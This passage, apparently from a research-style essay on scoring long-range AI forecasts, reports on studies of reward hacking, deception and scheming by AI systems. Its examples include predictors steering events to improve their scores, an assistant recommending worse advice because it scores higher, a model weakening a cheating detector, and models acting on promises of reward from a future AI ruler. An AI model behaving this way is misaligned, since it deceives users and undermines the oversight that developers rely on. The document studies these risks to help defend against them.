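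*Reciprocal scoring* relies on choosing the peers carefully. The organisers recruit people with strong track records, split them into separate teams, and pay each person according to how close they come to the other team's median forecast. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate the incentives with three forecasters asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Any of the three answers is stable once everyone gives it, because nobody gains by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they have to do it too to win.

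The scheme could also discourage people from using information that only they have. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to solve this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it should use it.

In a randomised test in June 2021, 1,284 people answered ten questions about the end of that month, on matters such as oil prices and Covid cases. The researchers offered some of them prizes for accuracy, others prizes for matching a panel of proven forecasters, and the rest prizes by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group. When the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast and not just its midpoint, the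 accuracy group did slightly better than the panel group, at −0.61 against −0.51. These results suggest that rewarding people for matching a good panel can replace rewarding them for accuracy over a period of less than four weeks. They don't show whether this works over decades, when the panel itself may have little idea what will happen.

Karger and colleagues then asked two teams of a dozen top forecasters how much 13 policies would reduce US deaths from Covid. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. The forecasters also predicted total Covid deaths. Their median for 2020, given in early August, was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September. Forecasters lose no money for an error that both teams share. In a survey afterwards,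 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

### Markets that close without an answer

In an ordinary *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. If a market instead paid out at its own closing price, a rich trader could push the price wherever they liked, and nobody could count on making money by pushing it back.

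Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to solve this with a market in which forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what they privately know and gives a new probability. After every forecast the market has a small, fixed chance of closing, and whoever forecast last then stands in for the truth. If the previous forecast was *q*, yours is *p* and the last one is *r*, you receive

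*r* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Say you move the forecast from 50% to 70%. You gain 0.17 if the last forecaster says 80% and lose 0.17 if they say 40%. If everyone repeats 50%, everyone scores zero.

The last forecaster has seen your forecast, so you might try to make them more certain, because two confident forecasts that agree pay better than two hesitant ones. The market therefore pays the final *k* forecasters a flat fee and scores only the earlier ones. By the time it closes, *k* people with their own evidence have diluted your influence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the possible distortion shrinks in proportion to (1 − δ)ᵏ, where δ is a minimum for how informative each person's evidence is. With δ = 0.1, forty later forecasters reduce the distortion to about 1.5% of its starting value.

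The proof shows that honesty is a forecaster's best strategy if everyone else is honest. It assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same prior beliefs, and have evidence that is independent given the true answer. That last condition seems doubtful for 2050, since most people who forecast the end of cash will have read the same few reports. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest putting *k* trusted people at the end of the market. Backward induction then works as it does in Arun's chain, with the trusted people taking the place of the election result.

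They left testing to others, and there is little evidence so far. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid out on the final prices, which later turned out to be right 75% of the time. But the traders had thought they were in an ordinary market and would be paid according to the replication results, so their success is no evidence that people forecast well when they know the results won't affect their pay.

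### Checking forecasts against logic

Anyone can also check a model's forecasts for contradictions before the outcome is known. Suppose a model forecasts a 90% chance that cash will disappear by 2050 if parliament passes a law letting shops refuse it, and a 50% chance if parliament doesn't. If the model also puts the chance of the law passing at 50%, its overall forecast has to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. If its overall forecast is 40% instead, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, although nobody can tell which.

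Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested a range of language models on ten such rules. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's contradictory probabilities. For example, a model that gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite allows a sure profit of about 0.01. They then compared these results with the models' Brier scores on questions that had since resolved.

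More consistent models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for the rule that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. It reached 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. Other rules tracked accuracy much less closely. On the news questions, models that did better at making the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% were, if anything, less accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that part of the pattern arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

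The correlation between consistency and accuracy also seems to disappear when a forecaster is optimized for consistency. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules they targeted, but didn't reliably improve on the other rules or in accuracy. A model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks perfectly. Consistency is therefore useful for catching bad forecasters but risky as a training reward. The team has also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so people can eventually test whether early consistency predicted accuracy over a longer period.

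### Practising on the past

The archive model needs none of these substitutes because its questions already have answers, but those answers must not be in its training text. A model trained on text about the years 1995 to 2020 could reproduce from that text whether a country gave up paper cheques, without forecasting it. Developers therefore use events that happened between the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training text ends, and today. The model answers each question several times, developers score each answer against the recorded outcome, and training makes the better answers more likely.

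The results have been good. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a system trained on 100,000 old questions, most of them synthetic. It reached a Brier score of 0.190, better than much larger models, and made a 10% return on simulated bets. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained an open model on about 10,000 questions. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally ahead of the best general models in the comparison, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. However, the training questions ran up to December 2025, and the test questions came from the second quarter of that year. The model hadn't seen the test questions, but it may have learned from its training what happened in 2025.

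Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also let the model search for itself during training, with several filters against leaked answers. The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. That gap is too small to rank them, but the trained model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

The scoring rule also affects training. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. It keeps every forecast between 0.1% and 99.9%, because the penalty for a confident mistake could otherwise be unlimited. Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score, perhaps because its penalties are capped.

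Leaked answers are the main danger. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used one language model to write questions from about 248,000 news articles and another to filter them, which left 52,183 questions. When they skipped the step that removed giveaways from the wording, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to rely on hints. With the filters, their small model matched much larger commercial ones on events from May to August 2025, all later than its training questions.

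Search engines also leak later information, even when the user asks only for old pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 41% of them, at least one page directly revealed the answer. Some publishers had updated old articles, and others displayed links to newer stories beside them. A model had a Brier score of 0.10 when it read the leaky pages and 0.24 when it read leak-free ones (lower is better), so leakage can make a forecaster look much more accurate than it is. Chandak and colleagues avoided search engines for this reason and used fixed monthly snapshots of the news.

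Hindsight also affects which questions people ask. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions written after the event differ systematically from those people would have asked at the time. The surest protection is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that asks a model questions each evening, looks up the answers the following evening and trains the model on them. It discards questions whose answers it can't find by then, so the model only practises forecasting one day ahead.

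Past questions allow training on longer forecasts, but only up to the length of the gap between the model's cutoff and today. A gap of a few months would have been enough to train Requiem on three-month election forecasts. Text that ends in 2022 allows forecasts of about four years. To practise 24-year forecasts, a model could not have read anything written after 2002. For 2050, developers have to hope that skill at short-range forecasting carries over, and the evidence for that is mostly indirect. *OpenForecaster*, a post on Chandak and colleagues' project, reports that training on past questions reduced contradictions in forecasts for 2025 to 2028 by 15% on the betting measure, but contradictions between forecasts for an event and for its opposite rose by 46%. A model may also be able to distinguish practice questions from live ones about 2050 and, like Requiem, may forecast carefully only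 on questions it predicts will be checked.

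## Predictors whose forecasts change what they predict

In 2019 Abram Demski wrote a story about a company whose machine, the Predict-O-Matic, only answers questions about the future. Its training rewards only accuracy. But people act on its forecasts, and the characters argue about whether it will end up making self-fulfilling ones.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani proved that some forecasts can stay correct after publication, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts. Machine-learning researchers now use the term *performative prediction*, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation where making a prediction can change reality.

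Short-sightedness doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a predictor makes one forecast and cares only about its score. If the score arrives after the event, the forecast has time to influence the event and therefore the score. Tom is in this position with his bet on cash, and ignoring later rewards makes no difference to him because he has only one reward.

### A bank run that depends on the forecast

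Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run this month. The higher the number, the more money readers withdraw, so the true chance *f* depends on the forecast:

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.05)(*p* − 0.5)(*p* − 0.95)

The last term is zero when *p* is 5%, 50% or 95%. Those three forecasts are *self-confirming*, because publishing any one of them makes it correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a similar bank with self-confirming forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%.

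If the true chance of an event is *f* and the forecast is *p*, the expected Brier penalty is *f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)². The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows *f*, and the second is the forecaster's squared error.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% | 0.036 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
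| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| 100% | 96.4% | 0.036 |

A score-maximizer that had to choose a self-confirming forecast would avoid 50%, because its penalty is about five times that of 5% or 95%. It would have no preference between 5% and 95%, although 5% leaves the bank sound and 95% almost certainly ruins it. If the highest self-confirming forecast were 97% instead, its penalty would be 0.029, and the score-maximizer would choose it even though it would almost certainly cause a run.

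The table also shows that 0% and 100% score better than any self-confirming forecast. A forecast of 0% is slightly too low, but publishing it calms depositors, which makes the outcome easier to predict and improves the score by more than the error reduces it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an inaccurate forecast can outscore a self-confirming one under every strictly proper scoring rule, even when only one self-confirming forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming, unless it is an extreme such as 0%.

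The error can be large. Suppose the chance of a run on a second bank is 15% plus half the published forecast. The only self-confirming forecast is 30%, with an expected penalty of 0.21. Publishing 0% lowers the chance to 15% and the expected penalty to 0.15, so the predictor does best by announcing that a run is impossible when the chance is 15%.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to the truth. Rewards for accuracy vary so much under these rules that a human expert might earn millions of dollars near 67% and a few cents near 50%. No proper scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

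The predictor described so far searches for the best score, but ordinary training may not produce such a predictor. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some training methods, which hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast, lead to self-confirming forecasts instead. Suppose the AI starts by publishing a 40% chance of a run for many banks like the first one. About 37% of them suffer runs, so training moves the forecast to 37%. The next rounds bring it to 34% and 29%, and it eventually settles at 5%, even though the training doesn't search for outcomes that are easy to predict.

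That is a good reason to doubt that the Predict-O-Matic would steer events by default. But it doesn't protect the banks, because if the AI had started at 60%, the same process would have raised its forecast to 95%. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* adds that a predictor doesn't need a detailed model of itself to cause this problem. A general belief that very accurate predictors exist could be enough.

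### Moving the score to today

Now suppose a panel of experts scores the newspaper's forecast this afternoon. If the experts correctly estimate the chance of a run after publication, the penalty is (*p* − *f*)². This penalty has no uncertainty term, so the newspaper is no longer rewarded for making the bank's future more predictable. Publishing 0% now has a small penalty, while 5%, 50% and 95% all have a penalty of zero. The score therefore rewards honesty but still doesn't favour a sound bank over a ruined one.

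The experts may also be wrong, or the predictor may persuade them. If its argument leads them to estimate 60%, a forecast of 60% gets a perfect score, even though publishing it would raise the true chance to 63%. The predictor's score doesn't depend on whether the bank then survives.

| | Score after the bank's fate is known | Score from a panel today |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom it pays to influence** | Depositors and anyone else who can affect the bank | The panel |
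| **Time available** | From publication until the outcome | Until the panel decides |
| **Reward for a predictable outcome** | Yes | No |
| **What exposes a bad forecast** | The outcome | Only the panel's judgement |

Having a panel of experts score a 2050 forecast now reduces the time in which meddling could improve the score from 24 years to an afternoon. But the company gives up the only decisive check on accuracy, which is what actually happens in 2050. It can stop the forecast from persuading the panel by having the panel seal its own estimate first, but then the experts have to guess what the forecast will say before they can allow for its effects. If they ignore those effects, they are estimating what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

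### Forecasts that nobody reads

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*. An *oracle* is an AI that people restrict to answering questions. In this version, a random device occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it. The oracle's score depends only on the accuracy of the erased answers, measured once the outcomes are known. The oracle therefore does best by always predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

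Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of a run when the newspaper publishes nothing. The oracle's best answer is then 10%, and it gains nothing from frightening or calming depositors.

The scheme requires many questions. If the device erases 1% of answers, the company has to ask a million questions to get 10,000 scores. The scheme also doesn't allow earlier scoring. For a question about 2050, the erased answer has to stay unread for 24 years before anyone can score it.

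Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer which assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong world once someone does. For example, a regulator who reads that a bank has a 70% chance of failing might lend it money and reduce the chance to 10%. The 70% was still useful as an estimate of the risk without the loan, but it is no longer a forecast of what will happen.

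Erasing one answer also doesn't remove every influence. Suppose two copies of an oracle answer the same question, and the newspaper erases only one answer. If a copy recognises that the other will reason the same way, it could choose 95%, expecting the other's published forecast of 95% to cause the run. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but that this depends on the exact counterfactual, how the model represents it and how several oracles interact. It warns that the versions people know how to build are less safe than some they don't know how to build.

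According to the summary *Oracle paper*, Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design limits how much information an answer can carry. This leaves less room for a manipulative argument, but even a choice between "5%" and "95%" is enough to save or ruin the bank.

In 2023 Hubinger and several other researchers proposed asking a language model to predict the text of a document under imaginary conditions described in the prompt, for instance that a careful human expert wrote it and that no powerful AI influenced it. They considered this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from such models. The main danger is that the model assigns a high probability to a hostile AI having written the document and predicts what that AI would write. This is harder to rule out for documents dated further in the future, so asking for a newspaper from 2050 is riskier than asking for one from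 next month.

### Separate forecasts for each response

A predictor can also give a separate forecast for each action its readers might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) has an example in which officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a wave of Covid cases exceeds 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the wave and any other forecast allows it, so no single number can be right. But the forecast "0% with distancing and 100% without" is correct whatever the officials do.

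Conditional forecasts are harder to score because only one of the conditions comes true. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing if the regulator lends it money and a 95% chance if the regulator refuses. The regulator will choose the option with the lower forecast chance of failure. If the predictor honestly reports both numbers, the regulator lends and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the predictor says that lending brings a 99% chance of failure, the regulator refuses, so nobody tests the 99% forecast and the expected penalty falls to 0.0475.

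*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several predictors compete, so that one predictor's gain is another's loss. Steering the regulator towards the more predictable option then gives no predictor an advantage, since it makes the task easier for all of them. But scoring a forecast about 2050 still requires waiting for the outcome or finding a substitute for it.

### Training on data the predictor could not have affected

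The archive model can be trained without waiting for outcomes, and its forecasts can't change the past events it trains on. But its data is old and may be a poor guide to how people will react to an AI's forecasts. A company might therefore be tempted to train several archive models, publish all their forecasts and keep whichever proves most accurate. That would reward steering again, because a model whose forecasts caused the events they predicted would look accurate and be kept.

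Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this kind of selection on very simple learning systems. In their first test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The best guess for a single round is zero for both. But if the program guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty in the current round and reduces the penalty in the next.

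Ordinary training produced programs that guessed close to zero and ignored this opportunity. The team then kept the same penalty formula but added *population-based training*, which runs many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad guess to make the future easier to predict.

The second test is the game Carlsmith describes, in which agents can give to their future selves, and some Q-learning agents kept giving. In the original version, giving lowers an agent's score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. Population-based training similarly led many programs to give when they would otherwise almost always have refused.

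Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another program benefits from its sacrifice. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most cases, but in one setting cooperation still reached 20%.

They also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made it more accurate at predicting clicks, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the audience shifted faster towards a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't make use of their influence on users. Context swapping didn't work in this simulation.

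These are early results from tiny systems, and the test has been hard to apply to language models. One of the paper's authors later suggested training a language model on the cooperation game with immediate rewards only. But a model that cooperates might just be imitating a cooperative person, or it might recognise the game because the paper was in its training data.

In 2022 Murphy and Megan tried a different test on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They used 1,088 prompts asking for a random choice between options A and B, one of which was toxic. Three of the four models favoured the letter next to the harmless option, while the original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. Murphy and Megan first thought that the models were looking ahead to the text they would have to write. They later realised that a model without foresight could show the same preference if it had learned to avoid letters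 next to toxic words.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests newer models as agents with realistic tools and measures how often they break rules to help them finish a task. Violations were rare overall but became more common when breaking the rule was more useful or was necessary for success. Raising the stakes had less effect. The study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests, but it didn't test whether forecasters steer outcomes to improve their scores.

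### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a predictor, called Scientist AI, that has no stake in its forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), presents a formal safety argument for the design. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Canada and Germany have since pledged up to $300 million, according to a LawZero release on PR Newswire.

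The first step is to label the training data. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company says its product is safe, the data records that the company said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is. The aim is to stop the predictor from adopting the goals and biases of the people whose words it reads.

The second step is *consequence-invariant training*. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what its published forecasts bring about. They also must not choose between saved versions of the model by comparing their accuracy after release, which rules out the kind of selection that caused problems in Krueger's tests. Later events can enter the data only for a new training run. A forecast about 2050 is never scored against what happens in 2050, so the predictor has no reward to gain by influencing what happens then.

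Scientist AI is designed to account for people reading its forecasts. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, the predictor would estimate the chance of a run after each possible announcement. Separate software, whose rules people can inspect, would find the self-confirming forecasts at 5%, 50% and 95% and choose one, for instance the safest. If no forecast is self-confirming, as in the Covid example, the software can publish the forecast with the smallest error.

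A *guardrail* then compares publishing a forecast with saying nothing. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% if the system says nothing, which is odds of 1 to 9. Publishing a forecast of 95% would raise the odds to 19 to 1, which is 171 times higher. The system withholds the forecast if the natural logarithm of this ratio, here about 5.1, exceeds a chosen limit.

Bengio and colleagues also try to bound the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. They consider harms that need many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly calling dangerous actions safe. The probability that training produces a predictor that would cause such harm is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and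 *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

These numbers are only an illustration, because Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* and *C* are small but don't measure them. They specify what the labelling must achieve but don't give a finished method for it. Their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents that people build on top of the predictor, or the combined effects of several predictors. The paper doesn't include the experiments needed to test whether the design can compete with ordinary AI models.

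Heitzig sees a remaining weakness in the choice between self-confirming forecasts, which Bengio and colleagues leave to rules that people have approved. He would remove the choice by having the system report a range. In his simplest version, the range runs from the chance if the system says nothing to the self-confirming value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For the newspaper's bank, the forecasts would move from 10% down to 5%, so the answer is "5% to 10%". This range depends on the starting value and omits the possibility of a self-confirming panic. Heitzig therefore offers a second version that includes every self-confirming value, but its answer for this bank would be "5% to 95%", which is too wide to help depositors much.

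## Models that want a high score today, and how later events can still influence them

Bengio wants a predictor with no stake in any score. Ordinary reinforcement learning may instead produce a *reward-seeker*, a model that aims for the score it receives rather than the task its developers wanted the score to measure. Whether a reward-seeker scored today is safely short-sighted depends on its exact goal and on whether it believes anyone could change the score later.

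Suppose Priya, who is 37, asks a reward-seeking assistant how to save for her retirement at 67. A cheap fund that tracks the stock market would serve her best, and the developer's reward model would give that answer 7 out of 10. An elaborate plan full of confident figures would leave her poorer but score 8, so the assistant recommends the plan. The reward model fixes the score within seconds, and what happens to Priya's savings over the next thirty years normally has no effect on it.

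### Three things a model could want

*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 Redwood Research essay by Alex Mallen, argues that reward is only one of several things a model might learn to want. Mallen uses "fitness-seekers" for models that want to do well in the process that selects AI behaviour, and describes three main types.

A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current episode, which Mallen defines as the set of actions that share a reward. An episode need not match a conversation. If the developer later asks the assistant to check its advice to Priya for mistakes, and scores the check separately, the check is a new episode, so the assistant has no reason to defend its earlier answer. An episode could also last thirty years, if the developer gave a single score for thirty years of annual meetings with Priya.

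A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares about whatever reinforces one particular action. In basic reinforcement learning this is the *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow the action, with later ones discounted:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode. Every action then has the same return, so a return-on-the-action seeker behaves just like a reward-on-the-episode seeker. The two can behave differently if the developer also rates each step separately, as in MONA. Suppose the assistant prepares Priya's plan in ten steps, and the rating for each step reinforces only that step. A reward-on-the-episode seeker, which wants the highest total, might accept a lower rating at step 3 to make step 4 look better. A return-on-the-action seeker would not, because step 4's rating doesn't reinforce step 3.

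A *deployment influence-seeker* wants to be the model that does the work after release, even if that means giving up reward. It cares about the future only as far ahead as the selection extends, perhaps to the next round of training or the end of its deployment. Mallen thinks a model that cares about its influence decades from now is more typically a *schemer*, which seeks deployment as a means to some long-term goal.

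Mallen doesn't discuss long-range advice, but his definitions imply the following.

| What the model wants | How far ahead it cares | What it tells Priya |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward over the episode** | To the end of the episode, which could be one reply or a whole deployment | The elaborate plan, because it scores 8 |
| **Return on the single action** | To the last reward that reinforces the action | The elaborate plan, with no sacrifice at one step for another step's rating |
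| **Continued deployment** | Until the company stops using it, or stops choosing between models | The elaborate plan if the company goes by customer ratings, or the cheap fund if actuaries check the advice before release |

None of the three gains anything from Priya having enough money at 67. All of them would recommend the cheap fund if the people or models judging them could tell that it was better.

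Their time spans would matter more in what Mallen calls an *honest test*. Developers truthfully offer a model a very high reward for bad behaviour, and will withdraw the model if it accepts. A pure reward-seeker accepts, because being withdrawn tomorrow doesn't reduce its reward today, while an influence-seeker declines. Mallen thinks many models won't believe the offer, so the result may be hard to interpret.

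It is also unclear what a reward-seeker does when nobody is scoring it, as may happen when Priya asks her question after training. Mallen finds it plausible that the model would act as though it were still in training. A model that slacked off whenever it thought training was over would have lost reward each time it was wrong.

### Whose reward counts

A model might also want reward beyond the current episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) points out that the texts models learn from usually refer to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. A model that thinks of itself this way could want high scores for every copy. The essay's evidence is a transcript from a model that researchers had trained to cheat. When someone asked it to write instructions for a cheating detector, it reasoned about how to weaken them subtly, although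 nobody would use the detector on it in that episode.

Training can discourage this if episodes affect one another. For example, developers might reward a model in a separate episode for confessing to tricks it used earlier. A model that hides its tricks so that other copies can keep using them loses that reward. It might then come to care only about the current episode, or it might keep its wider aims but stop acting on them during training. The essay's tentative guess is a 55% chance that a reward-seeker in the near future would care only about the current episode and a 45% chance that it would have wider aims. The 45% consists of a 25% chance that it would protect those aims by not acting on them during training and a 20% chance that it wouldn't protect them.

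### Scores that change later

Even a model that wants only a high score for its current answer has to consider when that score becomes final. Suppose the developer regrades some old conversations each year with hindsight and trains on the new grades. Regrading would lower the score of Priya's elaborate plan from 8 to 2 and leave the cheap fund at 7. If the chance of regrading is *p*, the elaborate plan's expected final grade is 8 − 6*p*, so a model that wants a high final grade prefers the cheap fund once *p* exceeds one in six.

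Regrading therefore improves the advice, but it also gives the model a stake in what happens in the meantime. The model would benefit if Priya never complained, or if someone more lenient did the regrading. If the advice counts as a single step, the model would have this stake even with a discount rate of zero, as Tom does with his sealed forecast.

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), Mallen argues that many fitness-seekers may not care about events years away, because only fairly immediate consequences ever affected how well they did in training. This would give some protection against long-term offers from outsiders. Mallen notes that developers would weaken this protection by rewarding models for results measured much later, including with rewards built from recursive forecasts, because a model that responds to long-term rewards may also respond to such offers.

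### Promises of later reward

Mallen had written an essay about such offers in February 2026, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* In Redwood Research's summary, satisfying many reward-seekers takes few resources, because a high score is only a number. A person or an AI that hopes to gain power could promise a model reward later in exchange for help now. Mallen thinks it is plausible, though quite uncertain, that nobody would have to make the promise. A model could reason that whoever ends up in control will probably use a few resources to reward the AIs that helped, and act on that guess.

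How strongly this would influence a model depends on how much reward it thinks it could get. On a scale that stops at 10, a 1% chance of a perfect score in 2050 is worth at most 0.1 points, which doesn't make up for losing one point today. If the model thinks a future ruler could give it 1,000 points, the same chance is worth 10 points. Different possible rulers might also reward opposite behaviour, so the model's guess about who will rule matters too. Mallen suggests making it look likely that developers will stay in control, and trying to train models to respond only to rewards from developers.

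The promise also has to be credible. A similar problem in philosophy is *Parfit's hitchhiker*, in which a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if she expects him to pay her when they reach town. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying. Redwood Research notes that reinforcement learning in theory favours agents that wouldn't pay. But a future ruler would give up almost nothing by rewarding its helpers, so even a slight regard for them would be enough for it to keep its promise. Mallen suggests that when a model monitors other AIs, developers could avoid keeping a record of the monitor's output, so that nobody can train on it later.

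A reward that arrives in 2050 gives a model no reason to act if the model values only immediate reward, but doubt about the current date could still influence it. Mallen cites Carlsmith's speculation that a short-sighted model might believe the present conversation is a simulation run by an AI that has already taken over and that rewards models for having helped it. From the model's perspective, that reward would arrive immediately.

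### A button that costs someone else ten points

*Open Problems with Myopia* examines this kind of reasoning using a button that gives +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Each agent values only the reward in its own episode, but it would still like a deal in which it refrains from pressing if and only if its predecessor did. Compared with everyone pressing, the agent gives up 1 and avoids losing 10, so it gains 9.

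The agents can't negotiate across episodes, but exact copies can still infer from their own choice what their predecessor did, and so refrain. A much weaker resemblance is also enough. Suppose an agent thinks its predecessor pressed with probability *p* if the agent presses, and with probability *q* if the agent refrains. The expected reward is then 1 − 10*p* for pressing and −10*q* for refraining, so refraining is better whenever *p* − *q* is more than 0.1.

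An agent that follows *causal decision theory* considers only what its choice causes. Its predecessor has already acted, so *p* equals *q* and pressing scores 1 point more than not pressing. The essay favors agents that reason this way but warns that a causal agent could see that cooperators score higher and change itself into one.

In another version, the button still gives +1 at once, but pressing it takes 10 points from every agent later than step 1,000, including the one that presses it if it is past that step. Here the agent doesn't have to treat its choice as evidence about anyone else. If it assigns a probability of *p* to being past step 1,000, it expects 1 − 10*p* from pressing, so it refrains when *p* is above 10%. If it knows only that it is somewhere in a run of 1,100 steps, the chance that it is past step 1,000 is 100/1,100, or about 9%, so it presses. In a run of 1,200 steps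 the chance is about 17%, so it refrains, even though it cares only about its own reward.

The essay applies the same idea to a model that isn't sure whether it is in training or in use. Such a model might behave deceptively if it expects to gain more from deception in one case than it loses in the other.

### Whether training would teach agents to press

A reader commented on *Open Problems with Myopia* that policy-gradient training should teach agents not to cooperate in situations like the first version of the button. Suppose an agent presses at random half the time. Half of its episodes begin with a loss of 10, whatever it does next. Pressing gives an average score of 1 − 5 = −4 and refraining gives −5, so training makes pressing more likely. Eventually the agent always presses and gets −9 in every episode, although it would get 0 by always refraining.

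This reply seems right for agents trained this way on such problems. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith similarly explains that the training reinforces the actions that did well within an episode, not the behaviour that led to a good episode in the first place. He calls his understanding hazy and recommends checking the details of each training process.

Some of those details could reverse the result. Some of Krueger's Q-learning agents kept giving to their successors. A Q-learning agent that has mostly refrained from pressing could keep refraining for the same reason. Its estimated value for refraining stays near 0, while its estimated value for pressing may still be near −9 from a period when it pressed all the time. Selection between agents can also favor patient ones, as it did in Krueger's population-based training.

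The reply is weaker when the agent is uncertain about its situation. In the 1,200-step version, an agent that can't tell the steps apart loses reward on average by pressing, so training would teach it to refrain too. The commenter was also still worried about models that think a future power may be simulating them. Training could penalise a model for acting on that belief if doing so reduced its reward now. But if the imagined reward and the real one favour the same behaviour during training, training would not discourage the belief, and the model could act on it later when the two rewards conflict.

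A model's goals may still change after training. Redwood Research warns that a mostly short-sighted model may have some slight long-term goals, and that these could prevail as the model reflects on what it wants. A long-term goal gives the model a reason to preserve that goal, while a wish for immediate reward gives it little reason to keep wanting reward.

### Measuring whether models follow the grader

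In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to measure how much real models seek reward. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes an unreleased training version of OpenAI's o3 model. A user asked the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

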